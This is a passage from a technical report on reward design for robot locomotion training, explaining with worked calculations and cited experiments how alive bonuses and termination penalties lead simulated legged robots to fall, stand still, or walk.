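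A robot that already has a rough gait would earn more reward by sinking to the ground than by continuing to walk, but it would earn even more by standing. If falling had earned more than every alternative, including the best available gait, the reward weights would need changing. The comparison needs repeating for commands that include a turn, since standing earns much less under those commands.

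### Changing one thing at a time

Scores calculated by hand show that the reward favours falling, but not that this is why the robot falls. Short training runs can test that. Rudin and colleagues train a flat-terrain policy in under four minutes. At that speed, an unmodified run and three variants, each repeated with five random seeds, take less than an hour and a half in total. Episode length is a better basis for comparison than return, because each variant changes the scale of the return.

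**Setting the penalties to zero** tests whether they are causing the early falls. The test also requires removing the air-time term, which is negative for short steps. If episodes then get longer, the penalties were preventing the robot from learning to stay up. They may have made the total reward negative, or penalised every large movement so heavily that the policy stopped exploring. If the robot still falls just as early, the penalties are probably not the cause.

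**Adding a constant to each step** leaves the penalties in place and changes only the value of staying up, so it is the more specific test. The constant should exceed the loss per step survived. In software that multiplies weights by the time step, a weight of 2 at 50 steps a second adds only 0.04 per step, which would cover the flailing robot's loss of 0.023 but not the loss of a robot with heavy joint penalties. If episodes get longer and the total reward per step was negative before, the net-negative reward is the likely cause of the falling. If the total was already positive, the constant may simply have made balancing easier to learn. A robot that stands still instead of walking also counts as a positive result, because the test is only about falling.

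One test is to switch off termination after a fall, so that the robot stays on the ground and keeps receiving rewards until the time-out. If it then learns to stay up, early termination was what made falling attractive. If it doesn't, early termination may still have been the cause. The robot may learn to lie still because a motionless robot incurs almost no penalties and may score better than a clumsy walker. Training may also fail because most of the data comes from robots struggling on the floor, which is why *DeepMimic* ends the episode after a fall.

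If none of these variants gets the robot to stay up, another useful test is to replace the whole reward with a constant +1 per step, which rewards only staying up. If the robot still falls, changing the reward weights will not solve the problem.

### Other causes of short episodes

The reset condition may be true from the start because the robot begins each episode in a posture that already counts as a fall. Menlo's *Tutorial 5*, for instance, ends an episode when the base tilts more than 70 degrees, so a sign error in the tilt calculation could fail a robot that is standing upright. Episodes are then extremely short from the first update, and their length does not depend on the robot's actions. They can still last more than one step. LeggedGym-Ex, for example, waits 0.1 seconds in a failed state before resetting, which is five steps at 50 steps a second. Logging which rule ended each episode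 is usually enough to confirm or rule this out.

A starting posture can also be within the joints' limits but too hard to recover from. In Reda and colleagues' tests on Walker2D, a policy trained and tested from nearly fixed joint angles scored 2,459, while one trained and tested from angles drawn from the joints' full range scored 585.

The scripted stand reveals a controller that is too weak to hold the robot up. The motor controller produces a torque proportional to the gap between the target angle and the actual angle, minus a damping term, so at rest each joint has to sag before it can support any load. A joint that carries 20 newton-metres sags by one radian if the stiffness is 20 newton-metres per radian, and by a quarter of a radian if it is 80. The torque limits can also be too low. Reda and colleagues describe an experiment by Farzad Abdolhosseini (2019) that multiplied the default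 limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6, and below some threshold the character could not learn to walk. A four-legged robot that collapses when commanded to hold its default posture almost certainly has one of these problems, but a two-legged robot might topple under fixed targets even with strong motors, because it needs active balance.

In *failed exploration*, the robot falls because it has not found anything better, even though staying up would earn more reward. Episode length stays low without a clear downward trend, return stays flat instead of rising towards zero, and the total reward per step may well be positive. When Rudin and colleagues moved their set-up to the two-legged robot Cassie, they needed an additional reward for standing on one foot before it learned a walking gait. They also found that training went poorly when each robot contributed fewer than about 25 consecutive steps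 to an update, a problem unrelated to the sign of the reward.

*Time-outs treated as failures.* Rudin and colleagues trained with and without bootstrapping at time-outs, on flat and rough terrain. Bootstrapping greatly reduced the critic's error and raised total reward by roughly 10 to 20 per cent, though they note that learning can succeed without it. Reda and colleagues ran a similar comparison with TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience, and averaged ten runs per setting. Bootstrapping improved results significantly, particularly on Ant and HalfCheetah, where episodes reach the time limit more often.

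That pattern makes the error a poor explanation for falls within the first half second, since those episodes never reach the time limit. It is a more likely cause when episodes are long but the return is lower than expected and the critic's error stays high. In LeggedGym-Ex, the setting to check is `send_timeouts`, which is on by default.

### Scoring the policy after a fix

Every common fix changes the reward, so training curves from before and after a fix are not comparable. For example, an alive bonus raises the return of a robot that only stands. To compare the policies trained before and after the fix, the designer can run both for the same fixed time, such as 20 seconds, under the same commands, and score them on the original reward. Reda and colleagues did part of this when they compared survival bonuses and left the bonus out of every test.

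A fixed-time score depends on how the time after a fall is treated. Suppose one robot walks for all 20 seconds and loses 0.2 per second, while another loses 0.5 per second and falls after 2 seconds. The table gives their scores under four conventions, with the same forward command as before.

| Time after a fall | Robot that walks | Robot that falls | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as zero | −4 | −1 | Falls |
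| Robot lies still and rewards continue | −4 | about +8 | Falls |
| Robot resets and continues until 20 seconds are up | −4 | −10 | Walks |
| Left out, and the score divided by time survived | −0.2 per second | −0.5 per second | Walks |

Counting the time after a fall as zero repeats the flaw that caused the problem. Letting the rewards continue is even worse in this case, because a robot lying still earns about 0.5 a second for obeying a command not to turn. Resetting the robot and continuing is the better default, since every policy then has to act for the full 20 seconds, but it adds no penalty for the fall itself. If the falling robot lost only 0.1 a second before each fall, it would score −2, higher than the one that walks.

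The evaluation should therefore report falls, distance and tracking error separately from the reward. Counting falls over 20 seconds requires no rule except that the robot is reset after each one. Distance should be measured only up to the first fall, because otherwise a robot could gain distance by lunging forward after every reset. Tracking error is fairest if the robot's speed is counted as zero from its first fall until the 20 seconds end. Averaging over upright time alone would give a misleadingly low error to a robot that tracked well for two seconds and then fell.

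Rudin and colleagues also measured success separately from reward. They commanded their robots to move forward at 0.75 metres per second and counted a success when a robot crossed the terrain without its base touching anything. Nearly all succeeded on stairs with steps up to 0.2 metres. On slopes steeper than 25 degrees, the robots could no longer climb but learned to slide down with moderate success. Sliding and walking would look the same in a count of falls, but sliding faster or slower than the commanded speed would show up in the tracking error.

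## Alive bonuses and the robot that stands still

The simplest way to keep a robot from gaining by falling is to add a constant *b*, called the *alive bonus* or survival bonus, to its reward on every step until it falls. If *b* exceeds the average loss per step, the total becomes positive, and falling cuts off further reward instead of further losses.

The table adds a bonus of 2 per second, or 0.04 per step, to three of the behaviours scored by hand in the previous section. The command is again to walk forward at 1 metre per second, with γ = 0.99.

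| Behaviour | Return without the bonus | Return with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | +0.8 | +4.8 |
| Rough walk | −1.6 | +2.4 |
| Lowering the trunk to the ground | −0.3 | +0.7 |

Lowering the trunk used to score better than the rough walk, but with the bonus it scores worst. Standing still beats the rough walk by 2.4 in both columns. Neither ends in a fall, so the bonus adds the same 4.0 to each.

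In general, if *T* is the number of steps before a fall, training with the bonus maximises

$$J_b = J_0 + b\,L, \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

where $J_0$ is the expected return under the original reward and *L* is the expected *discounted lifetime*. With γ = 0.99, *L* is 100 for a robot that never falls and about 22 for one that falls after 25 steps. Two policies that never fall have the same *L*, so no bonus, however large, can change which of them scores higher. When policies differ in how long they last, a larger bonus gives more weight to that difference, and a very large one turns the objective into staying up for as long as possible. A one-off penalty for falling involves much the same trade-off, as the next section works out.

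### What a risk of falling costs

Walking carries a risk of falling that standing mostly avoids, and this is how a bonus can favour standing. Suppose that a robot earns *r* per step under the original reward and has a probability *h* of falling on each step. It receives *r* + *b* now, and with probability 1 − *h* it is still up on the next step with the same prospects as before. Its expected return *V* therefore satisfies

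$$V = r + b + \gamma(1-h)V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{r+b}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

A risk of falling works like a lower discount factor, because it shrinks everything the robot would earn later.

Suppose walking earns *r* = 1 with *h* = 0.005, so the robot falls every 200 steps on average, or every 4 seconds at 50 steps a second. Standing earns *r* = 0.3 and never leads to a fall. The last column of the table gives the average time between falls at which walking and standing would be worth the same.

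| Bonus per step | Value of walking | Value of standing | Break-even time between falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9 | 30 | 0.8 s |
| 1 | 133.8 | 130 | 3.7 s |
| 5 | 401.3 | 530 | 15 s |

Walking wins without a bonus and still wins, narrowly, with a bonus of 1. With a bonus of 5, standing wins. Setting the two values equal gives the bonus at which the preference switches:

$$b^* = \frac{(1-\gamma)(r_{\text{walk}} - r_{\text{stand}})}{\gamma h} - r_{\text{stand}}$$

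Here the break-even bonus is about 1.11, but it depends strongly on how often the robot falls. It would be 6.8 if the robot fell every 20 seconds and only 0.05 if it fell every second. A bonus that is harmless for a robot that walks well can therefore make standing still the better choice for one that is still learning.

The break-even bonus also depends on the discount factor. In the example, it rises to about 7.1 with γ = 0.95. With γ = 0.999 it is negative, so standing is worth more than walking even without a bonus, because the standing robot receives 0.3 per step forever while the walker's reward lasts only 4 seconds on average. Raising γ to give later rewards more weight may therefore also make the robot less likely to walk.

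The same formula applies to the report's running example. Suppose a decent gait earns 1 per second under the original reward and standing earns 0.42. Without a bonus, walking is better if the robot lasts more than 1.4 seconds between falls. With the bonus of 2 per second, it has to last more than 8.3 seconds.

These figures assume that a robot loses all its future reward when it falls, which is how the learning algorithm treats a fall. In practice, someone can often pick the robot up and let it continue. If the designer finds that acceptable, a policy trained with a large bonus will be more cautious than the task requires.

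### A changed optimum or a local one

A robot may stand still because that is the best policy under its reward, or because training settled on a worse one. The fix depends on which of these happened.

If the bonus is 5 and even the best gait the robot could learn makes it fall every 4 seconds, standing is the best policy. Because the bonus has changed the optimum, neither longer training nor better exploration should make the robot walk.

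Now suppose that the bonus is 1 and that a robot using the best gait falls only every 40 seconds. Walking is then worth about 191 and standing 130, so walking is the optimum. But the robot has to learn that gait first, and an early attempt that earns 0.6 per step and falls every second is worth only 54. A robot that has learned to stand would have to pass through gaits worth much less than standing before it reached one worth more. PPO favours actions that improve on the current policy, so it tends to keep the robot standing. Standing is a *local optimum*, a policy that scores higher than all similar policies but lower than some very different one.

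The bonus doesn't create this gap, but it does widen it. Without a bonus, the early gait would be worth 20 and standing 30.

To tell the two cases apart, a designer needs a policy that already walks, perhaps from a run with a smaller bonus. The designer can then compare the discounted returns of the walking and standing policies, including the bonus in both. The previous section left such additions out because it compared how well the policies did the task, while this comparison shows which policy earns more under the training reward. If the walking policy scores higher, standing is a local optimum, and more exploration or an easier start may help. If the standing policy scores higher, the reward has to change.

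### Experiments with survival bonuses

Reda and colleagues directly tested the effect of the bonus's size. They used TD3 to train Walker2D, a two-legged character that can move only in a vertical plane, in the PyBullet physics simulator. The reward is forward speed plus the survival bonus, minus penalties for effort, unnecessary collisions and joints close to their limits. They trained the character with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, averaged ten runs for each, and left the bonus out when they tested the policies.

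| Survival bonus | What the character learned |
|---|---|
| 0 | To fall forward |
| 1 (the default) | To walk, with by far the highest score of the three |
| 5 | To balance without ever stepping forward |

The fall at a bonus of 0 differs slightly from the collapse described earlier. Walker2D earns reward for forward speed, so lunging forward earns some reward before the episode ends. The character may have fallen to collect that reward as well as to escape the penalties. Reda and colleagues conclude that a basic gait was too hard to discover without a bonus.

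Reda and colleagues describe both failures as local optima. This is plausible for the bonus of 5, because a character that walked for a whole episode would collect the same 5 per step as one that stood, and earn extra for its forward speed. But the experiment doesn't establish that TD3 could have found a gait steady enough to make walking worth more. They also warn that they used simple characters and a single algorithm, both of which might affect the results. The experiment tested too few bonus values to give a precise upper limit, only three, but it does show that a bonus can be too small or too large on the same task.

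They also found that standing is easier to learn when the policy outputs target joint angles than when it outputs torques. A policy that controls torques has to keep adjusting them to hold a posture. With target angles, the motor controller makes those adjustments, so the policy can stand by outputting the same targets on every step, and the survival bonus rewards it for doing so. Of the characters they tested, Walker2D was the most prone to standing still, so they started it from a wider range of joint angles for the first 180,000 steps and then returned to the default start. For the other characters, they instead doubled the standard deviation of the random noise that TD3 adds to its actions, from 0.1 to 0.2.

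The finding is relevant to ANYmal and other robots controlled through joint targets. However, fixed targets help a real two-legged robot less than they help Walker2D, because the real robot can also fall sideways.

Larger bonuses have made scores misleading in widely used benchmarks. In Humanoid-v1, a task in the MuJoCo physics simulator, the character receives 5 for each step without a fall. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, point out that the character can earn almost 5,000 by standing still for 1,000 steps. Other researchers had measured how quickly their algorithms learned locomotion by counting the episodes needed to reach a score of 2,500 or 5,280. The character could reach 2,500 by standing still for half an episode. Mania and colleagues considered neither threshold meaningful as a test of locomotion and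 used 6,000 instead.

Their own algorithm, Augmented Random Search, randomly changes the weights of a linear policy, runs the altered versions and moves the weights towards those with higher total rewards. With the bonus, it found policies that stood still for the full 1,000 steps. Mania and colleagues explain that the bonus discourages policies that fall early, which the search has to try before it finds ones that walk. They therefore subtracted the bonus during training and put it back for evaluation.

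The best Humanoid policies that Mania and colleagues trained this way averaged a total reward of more than 11,500 per episode. The alive bonus can account for at most 5,000 of that, so walking earned far more than standing even under the default reward. Standing was a local optimum, as they suspected, at least when rewards are summed over an episode without discounting.

Removing the bonus helped Mania and colleagues, who used random search, but hurt Reda and colleagues, who used TD3. This may be partly because the algorithms explore differently. TD3 adds noise to every action, whereas random search changes the policy once and then runs it without noise for a whole episode. Mania and colleagues suggest that the bonuses were probably added to help policies with random actions, which keep the body moving all the time. PPO also explores through random actions, so their success with random search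 is a poor reason to remove the bonus from a PPO run. Over 100 random seeds, their algorithm succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on the other tasks but only 20 per cent of the time on MuJoCo's two-legged Walker2d. They did not repeat the 100 runs with the bonus, so removing it may have had nothing to do with the lower success rate.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared four algorithms on the one-legged Hopper, with five runs for each. Hopper's survival bonus is worth about 1,000 over a full episode. The paper reports that DDPG, TD3's predecessor, learned only to survive until the time limit.

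| Algorithm | Average score on Hopper | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 1,632 | 607 to 2,370 |
| ACKTR | 2,546 | 1,875 to 3,217 |
| PPO | 2,715 | 2,589 to 2,847 |
| TRPO | 2,965 | 2,854 to 3,076 |

All four had the same reward, so the scores of the other three suggest that merely surviving was a local optimum here too. DDPG's average is well above 1,000, so at least some of its runs must have learned to move forward. Henderson and colleagues attribute DDPG's difficulty to exploration noise, which makes an unstable character fall suddenly, so the value of an action is hard to estimate.

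They recommend showing a trained policy's behavior along with its score. In another of their tasks, a simulated swimmer curled up and flailed for a return of about 130, and its rising learning curve looked like successful training. The swimmer can't fall, so this kind of local optimum can arise without a survival bonus.

### Standing still without a bonus

Standing still can earn more reward than walking even if there is no alive bonus and the robot never falls. Standing avoids most of the penalties, so it earns more whenever the extra penalties for walking exceed the extra tracking reward. This is why standing beats the rough walk in the first table of this section. Changing the bonus can't correct this, because both behaviours receive the same amount. The designer has to reduce the penalties or increase the reward for moving.

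Discounting can also lead a robot to delay moving. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained ANYmal to reach a target 1 to 5 metres away by the end of a 6-second episode. They gave the task reward only during the last second, based on the robot's distance from the target. They penalised torque, collisions and abrupt movement throughout the episode, and these penalties were larger when the robot walked. The robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run.

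The robot loses no task reward by waiting if it still arrives in time, and penalties count for less the later they come. Suppose it can walk to the target in 200 steps with a penalty of *c* per step, or run there in 100 steps with a penalty of 3*c* per step, and that waiting carries no penalty.

| Plan | Total cost without discounting | Cost with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk at once | 200*c* | 87*c* |
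| Wait for 150 steps, then run | 300*c* | 42*c* |

Running late incurs a 50% larger total penalty than walking early, but less than half the penalty after discounting. Rudin and colleagues note that a real robot's energy use should be minimised without discounting, but PPO needs a discount factor below 1 to train stably. They added a penalty of 1 whenever the robot moved at less than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from its target. Unlike an alive bonus, this penalty applies when the robot waits but not when it walks.

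They also rewarded movement towards the target early in training, and removed this reward once the robot earned half of the maximum task reward. The temporary reward helped the robot discover the task without affecting what the finished policy was trained to do.

In this setup, a robot can collect more total reward by waiting because the task reward comes only at the end. Under the velocity-tracking rewards described earlier, a robot that waits loses tracking reward at every time step, so it gains much less by delaying.

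The risk of falling returns on difficult terrain. *DTC* (2023), which combines a motion planner with a learned policy for a legged robot, reports that hesitation is common there. Most of the simulated robots try to cross and fail, while a few earn a higher average reward by standing still. Training then favours standing still, and the robots that do so gather no experience of crossing. *DTC* addresses this by rewarding consistency between successive motion plans, so that a robot gains by carrying out its earlier plan.

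Learning to move instead of standing still can be even harder when the robot's body changes during training. *Neural Approaches to Co-Optimization in Robotics* (2022) describes an algorithm that learns a controller and a body design together. When the four-legged Ant had to climb an incline, seven of eight runs ended with it balancing in place. This probably happened because the controller could not make most of the early designs move forward, so it learned to keep them all still. The algorithm then favoured large bodies that could balance with little energy, which made walking even harder. After a simple change to the reward, none of the eight runs got stuck balancing in place, and all of them beat the competing methods when scored on the original reward.

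### The size of the bonus in practice

Recent set-ups often use alive bonuses that are small relative to the task reward. *Parameter Tuning Guide*, which documents one published training configuration for Unitree's G1 humanoid, gives the bonus a weight of 0.15. Perfect velocity tracking is worth 1.5, an alternating gait up to 0.5, and lifting the feet up to 1. *Design Notes*, from a small project that trains a two-legged robot in Isaac Lab, gives an alive bonus of 0.6, compared with weights of 6 for forward progress and 4.8 for velocity tracking. That project also penalises stalling.

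The G1's bonus has little effect on the choice between standing and walking. Suppose the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second, tracking is scored with the function described earlier, and the other reward terms cancel out. Without a bonus, perfect walking is worth more than standing if the robot lasts more than 1.0 seconds between falls. The G1's bonus of 0.15 raises the threshold to 1.3 seconds, while a bonus of 5 would raise it to 11 seconds.

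An alive bonus of 0.15 also offsets very little of the penalties. The G1 configuration has a weight of −5 on tilting, and if the penalty grows with the square of the sine of the tilt, as it does in Isaac Lab, leaning by 10 degrees cancels the whole bonus. If an untrained G1 has a positive total reward, this is mainly because of the other positive terms. *Parameter Tuning Guide* recommends raising the alive bonus when survival should be the top priority, which can be useful early in a new configuration. If the robot gets stuck standing still, the guide recommends increasing the exploration bonus, a part of the PPO objective that encourages more random actions. This can help if standing still is a local optimum, but not if it is the best policy under the reward.

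Early in training, the commands may be a bigger reason for a G1 to stand still. Training begins with commanded speeds of at most 0.1 metres per second in each direction, and the range widens later. Under the same tracking function, a robot that stands still during this early stage receives at least 92 per cent of the tracking reward. A designer who sees the robot standing still at this stage should check the commands before changing the bonus.

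Larger bonuses are still in use, sometimes because the designer wants a cautious robot. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) gives a four-legged robot a survival bonus of 1 per step, with the stated aim of putting survival ahead of following commands in difficult situations. A robot that stops at the edge of a drop when commanded to walk forward is therefore behaving as intended. *Configuration and Hyperparameters*, part of the documentation for the locomotion package DRLoco, recommends a moderate bonus, reporting that about 20 per cent of the maximum possible reward per step made learning significantly faster.

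Recent evidence on the size of the bonus is mostly indirect. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a MuJoCo humanoid with an extra reward from a vision-language model that scored how the robot's gait looked, from 0 to 10. They requested a new score only every 200,000 steps and added the same amount to every step in between. They explain that such a reward cannot favour any particular posture and only changes how much the policy values survival, as adjusting the alive bonus would.

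Removing this reward from their full system, or varying its weight by a factor of four, had no measurable effect. But an average score of 5.74 adds only about 0.04 per step, on top of an ordinary alive bonus, and the robot's episodes lasted about two seconds. In a separate comparison without the part of the system that penalises rough movement, joint acceleration was 136 per cent higher with the reward. The null result is therefore weak evidence about bonuses of 1 or 5, and the experiment by Reda and colleagues is more informative.

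Fu and colleagues give the ordinary alive bonus only while the robot's torso is within a certain range of heights. A designer who reuses this kind of bonus on a new robot needs a range that suits that robot. Scripting the robot to stand is enough to check that it receives the bonus.

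## Termination penalties: how large, and what they are equivalent to

A *termination penalty* deducts a single amount *P* on the step when the robot falls. This makes falling worth less, whereas an alive bonus makes staying up worth more. The penalty works only if *P* exceeds the losses the robot avoids by falling.

Suppose again that the robot loses *c* on every step while it is upright. If it falls on the current step, its return from that step onwards is −*c* − *P*. If it never falls, its return is −*c*/(1 − γ), which equals −*c* − γ*c*/(1 − γ). Staying up therefore gives the higher return only if

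$$P > \frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}$$

With *c* = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the break-even penalty is 49.5. A penalty of 40 would lower the return for falling at once from −0.5 to −40.5, but staying up gives −50, so falling would still be the better choice.

An untrained robot can rarely stay up for long. If it avoids falling now but falls *n* steps later anyway, the delay changes its return by

$$(1-\gamma^n)\left(P - \frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

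The break-even penalty is the same as before, but the incentive is weaker. With a penalty of 60, the robot gains 10.5 by never falling but only 2.3 by delaying the fall half a second. Below 49.5, any delay lowers the return, so falling as early as possible is still best.

The required size of a termination penalty depends heavily on the discount factor γ, because the penalty has to outweigh the losses from a whole series of steps. An alive bonus only has to exceed the loss per step, whatever γ is.

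| γ | Break-even penalty for a loss of *c* per step | For *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9*c* | 4.5 |
| 0.95 | 19*c* | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 99*c* | 49.5 |
| 0.999 | 999*c* | 499.5 |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 may make a previously adequate penalty ten times too small.

For a real training run, the designer can estimate the minimum penalty by multiplying the average loss per step survived by γ/(1 − γ). The flailing robot from the earlier calculations loses about 0.023 per step, so the penalty must be above 2.3. With one sharply accelerating joint, the robot loses 0.055 per step and the minimum rises to 5.5. The designer has to measure the loss early in training, when it is largest.

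### What a weight of −200 amounts to

Isaac Lab's reward configuration for Unitree's H1, a full-sized humanoid robot, gives termination a weight of −200, while tracking the commanded velocity and tracking the commanded turning rate each have a weight of 1. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces this configuration.

The penalty applied is much smaller than its weight because the software multiplies every weight by the time step, according to Isaac Lab's *isaaclab.managers*. At 0.02 seconds per step, a fall subtracts 4 from the reward, and perfect tracking of both commands earns 0.04 per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, perfect tracking forever is worth 4.0. A robot that tracks perfectly would lose about that much by falling even without a penalty, so the penalty roughly doubles the loss from a fall.

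Dividing 4 by 99 gives the loss that the penalty can offset, about 0.04 per step or 2 per second. Whether that is enough depends on the other reward terms. The H1 configuration removes the penalty on vertical velocity, which caused most of the flailing robot's losses, and its air-time term can't go below zero, unlike the one that Rudin and colleagues used. The robot loses 0.8 per second if its hip and arm joints are a total of 4 radians from their default angles, and another 0.25 per second if both feet slide at half a metre per second. That leaves room for about 1 per second from the remaining penalties, including those inherited from a more general configuration. A robot that earns nothing from tracking still gains by falling if its losses total more than about 2 per second.

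The time step multiplies every reward term, so at a fixed 50 steps a second it doesn't change how the penalty compares with the other terms. The comparison does change if the designer changes the step length. mjlab also scales rewards this way by default, and according to its documentation, an episode's total reward is then the same at 50 steps a second as at 200. This is true of terms that apply throughout the episode, but not of a fall penalty, which applies only once. At 200 steps a second, a weight of −200 produces a penalty of 1 instead of 4, while a second of perfect tracking still earns 2. If the designer also raises γ to 0.9975 to keep the policy looking two seconds ahead, the penalty offsets a loss of only 0.5 per second. Restoring the original effect takes a weight of −800.

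Copying the penalty of 200 into other software can cause the opposite error. If the code deducts 200 for a fall without scaling it but multiplies every other term by 0.02, the penalty offsets about 100 per second of negative reward, fifty times as much as in the H1 configuration.

Published termination penalties are hard to compare without knowing the scale of the other rewards. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* deducts 4 for a fall. If that penalty is on the same scale as the paper's minimum reward of −50 per step, a robot near the minimum would lose more on its next step than by falling.

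### When a penalty and a bonus are equivalent

Suppose the robot receives a bonus *b* on every step, including the one on which it falls. If it falls on step *T*, its bonuses are worth

$$b\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = \frac{b}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^{T-1}\,\frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}$$

The first part of the result, *b*/(1 − γ), is the same for every policy. The rest is exactly the effect of a termination penalty of

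$$P = \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}$$

on step *T*, discounted back to the start. For a robot that never falls, the deduction is zero. A bonus of *b* and a penalty of γ*b*/(1 − γ) therefore always rank policies in the same order, provided that the task has no real time limit and the algorithm bootstraps at time-outs.

The previous section added a bonus of 2 per second, or 0.04 per step, to three scripted behaviours. The equivalent penalty is 3.96.

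| Behaviour | Original return | Return with the bonus | Return with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | +0.8 | +4.8 | +0.8 |
| Rough walk | −1.6 | +2.4 | −1.6 |
| Lowering the trunk to the ground | −0.3 | +0.7 | −3.3 |

The last two columns differ by 4.0 in every row, so choosing one over the other does not change which behaviour scores highest.

Some software withholds the bonus on the step when the robot falls. For instance, mjlab's `is_alive` function returns 1 only if the robot has not terminated on that step. The equivalent penalty is then *b*/(1 − γ), slightly larger than before. By this conversion, the H1's termination weight of −200 is equivalent to an `is_alive` weight of 2.

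If the critic is accurate, PPO also makes the same updates with the bonus as with the penalty, because each action has the same advantage. The bonus raises the correct value estimate for every upright state by *K* = *b*/(1 − γ). On a step without a fall, the bonus and the change in the estimates cancel, because *b* + γ*K* − *K* = 0. On the falling step there is no future estimate, so *b* − *K* remains, which equals the penalty, −γ*b*/(1 − γ).

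The critic's estimates usually start close to zero, so under a bonus every step looks better than expected until the critic has learned the offset *K*. Under a penalty, most steps look ordinary and the falling step looks very bad. Learning can therefore proceed differently under the two methods, even though they define the same best policy.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

In an undiscounted episode with a fixed length of *N* steps, a robot that falls on step *T* loses *b*(*N* − *T*) in bonuses, where *b* is the bonus per step. With a bonus of 0.04 and 1,000 steps, the robot loses 39 by falling on step 25 and 1 by falling on step 975, so no fixed penalty can match both. A penalty of 4 would be smaller than the lost bonuses for most of the episode and larger over the last 100 steps.

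Discounting confines most of this difference to the last few seconds. If γ = 0.99 and the algorithm doesn't bootstrap at the time limit, the equivalent penalty is

$$P_T = \frac{\gamma b\,(1-\gamma^{N-T})}{1-\gamma}$$

This is 3.93 with 500 steps left and 1.56 with 50 steps left, compared with 3.96 for an episode without a real limit. By default, mjlab treats the time limit as an artificial cut-off and bootstraps, but a designer can change one setting to declare that the task really ends there.

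A penalty can also lose its effect if the software applies it to robots that survive the whole episode. TheWill-Of-D (2025) reported in *FIX*, a proposed correction to K-Scale Labs' robot-training software, that reaching the maximum episode length triggered the termination penalty. If every episode ends with the same penalty and there is no discounting, the penalty is a constant and doesn't discourage falling. With γ = 0.99, it still discourages early falls, because a penalty 20 seconds away has almost no weight at the start. TheWill-Of-D warned that the policy might avoid gaits that are stable in the long term, but falling only brings the same penalty sooner, and the proposal includes no training results showing how much harm the error did.

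A similar mistake is easy to make in Isaac Lab, where each rule for ending an episode has a `time_out` setting that is off by default. If a designer adds a time limit and leaves the setting off, the software treats reaching the limit as a failure, so it applies the termination penalty and stops the algorithm from bootstrapping.

Rewards and penalties that depend on performance need more care. Vezzi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Learning of Highly Dynamic Motions with Rigid and Articulated Soft Quadrupeds*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to jump, and used different rules for two kinds of jump in the final stage of training:

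| Task | Episode reaches its time limit | Episode ends early |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping in place | No bonus or penalty | Penalty proportional to the greatest height reached |
| Jumping forward | Bonus proportional to height plus distance | No bonus or penalty |

The penalty and the bonus both grow with the jump. If they were fixed, deducting *B* for failure would differ from giving *B* for success only by a constant, apart from discounting. Under the rule for jumping in place, the penalty for failing is 2.5 times as large for a robot whose trunk reaches 0.8 metres as for one whose trunk never rises above its starting height of 0.32 metres. On its own, that favours low jumps when failure is likely. The rule for jumping forward favours high and long jumps because the robot receives the bonus only if it completes the episode. Vezzi and colleagues also reward height directly during the jump, which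 counteracts the incentive to jump low, and the robot learned both tasks.

### Why a neutral bonus would not prevent falls

It would be convenient to have an addition to the reward that helped training without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a class of additions with this property, called *potential-based shaping*. The designer assigns a number Φ(*s*), the potential, to every state, and adds

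$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward whenever the robot moves from state *s* to state *s*′. Over an episode, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so they all cancel. For a robot that starts in state $s_0$ and falls on step *T*, the additions come to

$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential doesn't depend on the policy, but the final state's potential matters because the robot can influence when it reaches that state. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) showed that the potential at the end of an episode must be zero for shaping to leave the best policy unchanged.

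An alive bonus fits this scheme except on the step when the robot falls. Giving every upright state a potential of −*b*/(1 − γ) adds exactly *b* to the reward on each step without a fall. But if the final potential is zero, the falling step adds *b*/(1 − γ), which is the usual *b* plus the discounted value of all the later bonuses the robot would have collected by staying up. With a bonus of 0.04 and γ = 0.99, the robot would receive 4.0 on the step when it fell. The discounted total of its bonuses would be the same whether it fell at once or never, so they would no longer discourage falling.

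An ordinary alive bonus can prevent falls because it does not refund the bonuses a robot loses by falling. In terms of potentials, it gives the fallen state the same potential as the upright states instead of zero. A termination penalty of *P* gives the upright states a potential of zero and the fallen state a potential of −*P*/γ. With γ = 0.99, deducting 0.04 for every step without a fall would cancel the effect of deducting 4 for a fall, and a robot with net-negative rewards would gain as much by falling as it did without either deduction.

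Adding a reward term that leaves the best policy unchanged can't make the robot walk if falling is the best policy under the original reward. But if walking is already best and the robot hasn't discovered it, potential-based shaping could still help. For example, with a potential that rises with trunk height, the robot would lose reward as soon as it began to sink, instead of only at the end of the fall. A bonus that isn't later taken back may change the best policy, although it often won't if the bonus is small.

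### What a very large penalty costs

Given how easily a penalty can be too small, a designer might be tempted to choose an enormous one. That makes the critic's job harder. If the robot has a probability *h* of falling on each step, the penalty alone gives the critic's one-step target a standard deviation of

$$P\sqrt{h(1-h)}$$

For a robot that falls every 200 steps on average, the standard deviation of the per-step termination penalty is 0.28 with a penalty of 4 and 14 with a penalty of 200. Perfect tracking in the H1 configuration earns only 0.04 per step. On average, one step in 200 includes the penalty, so the critic has to learn a large value from few examples.

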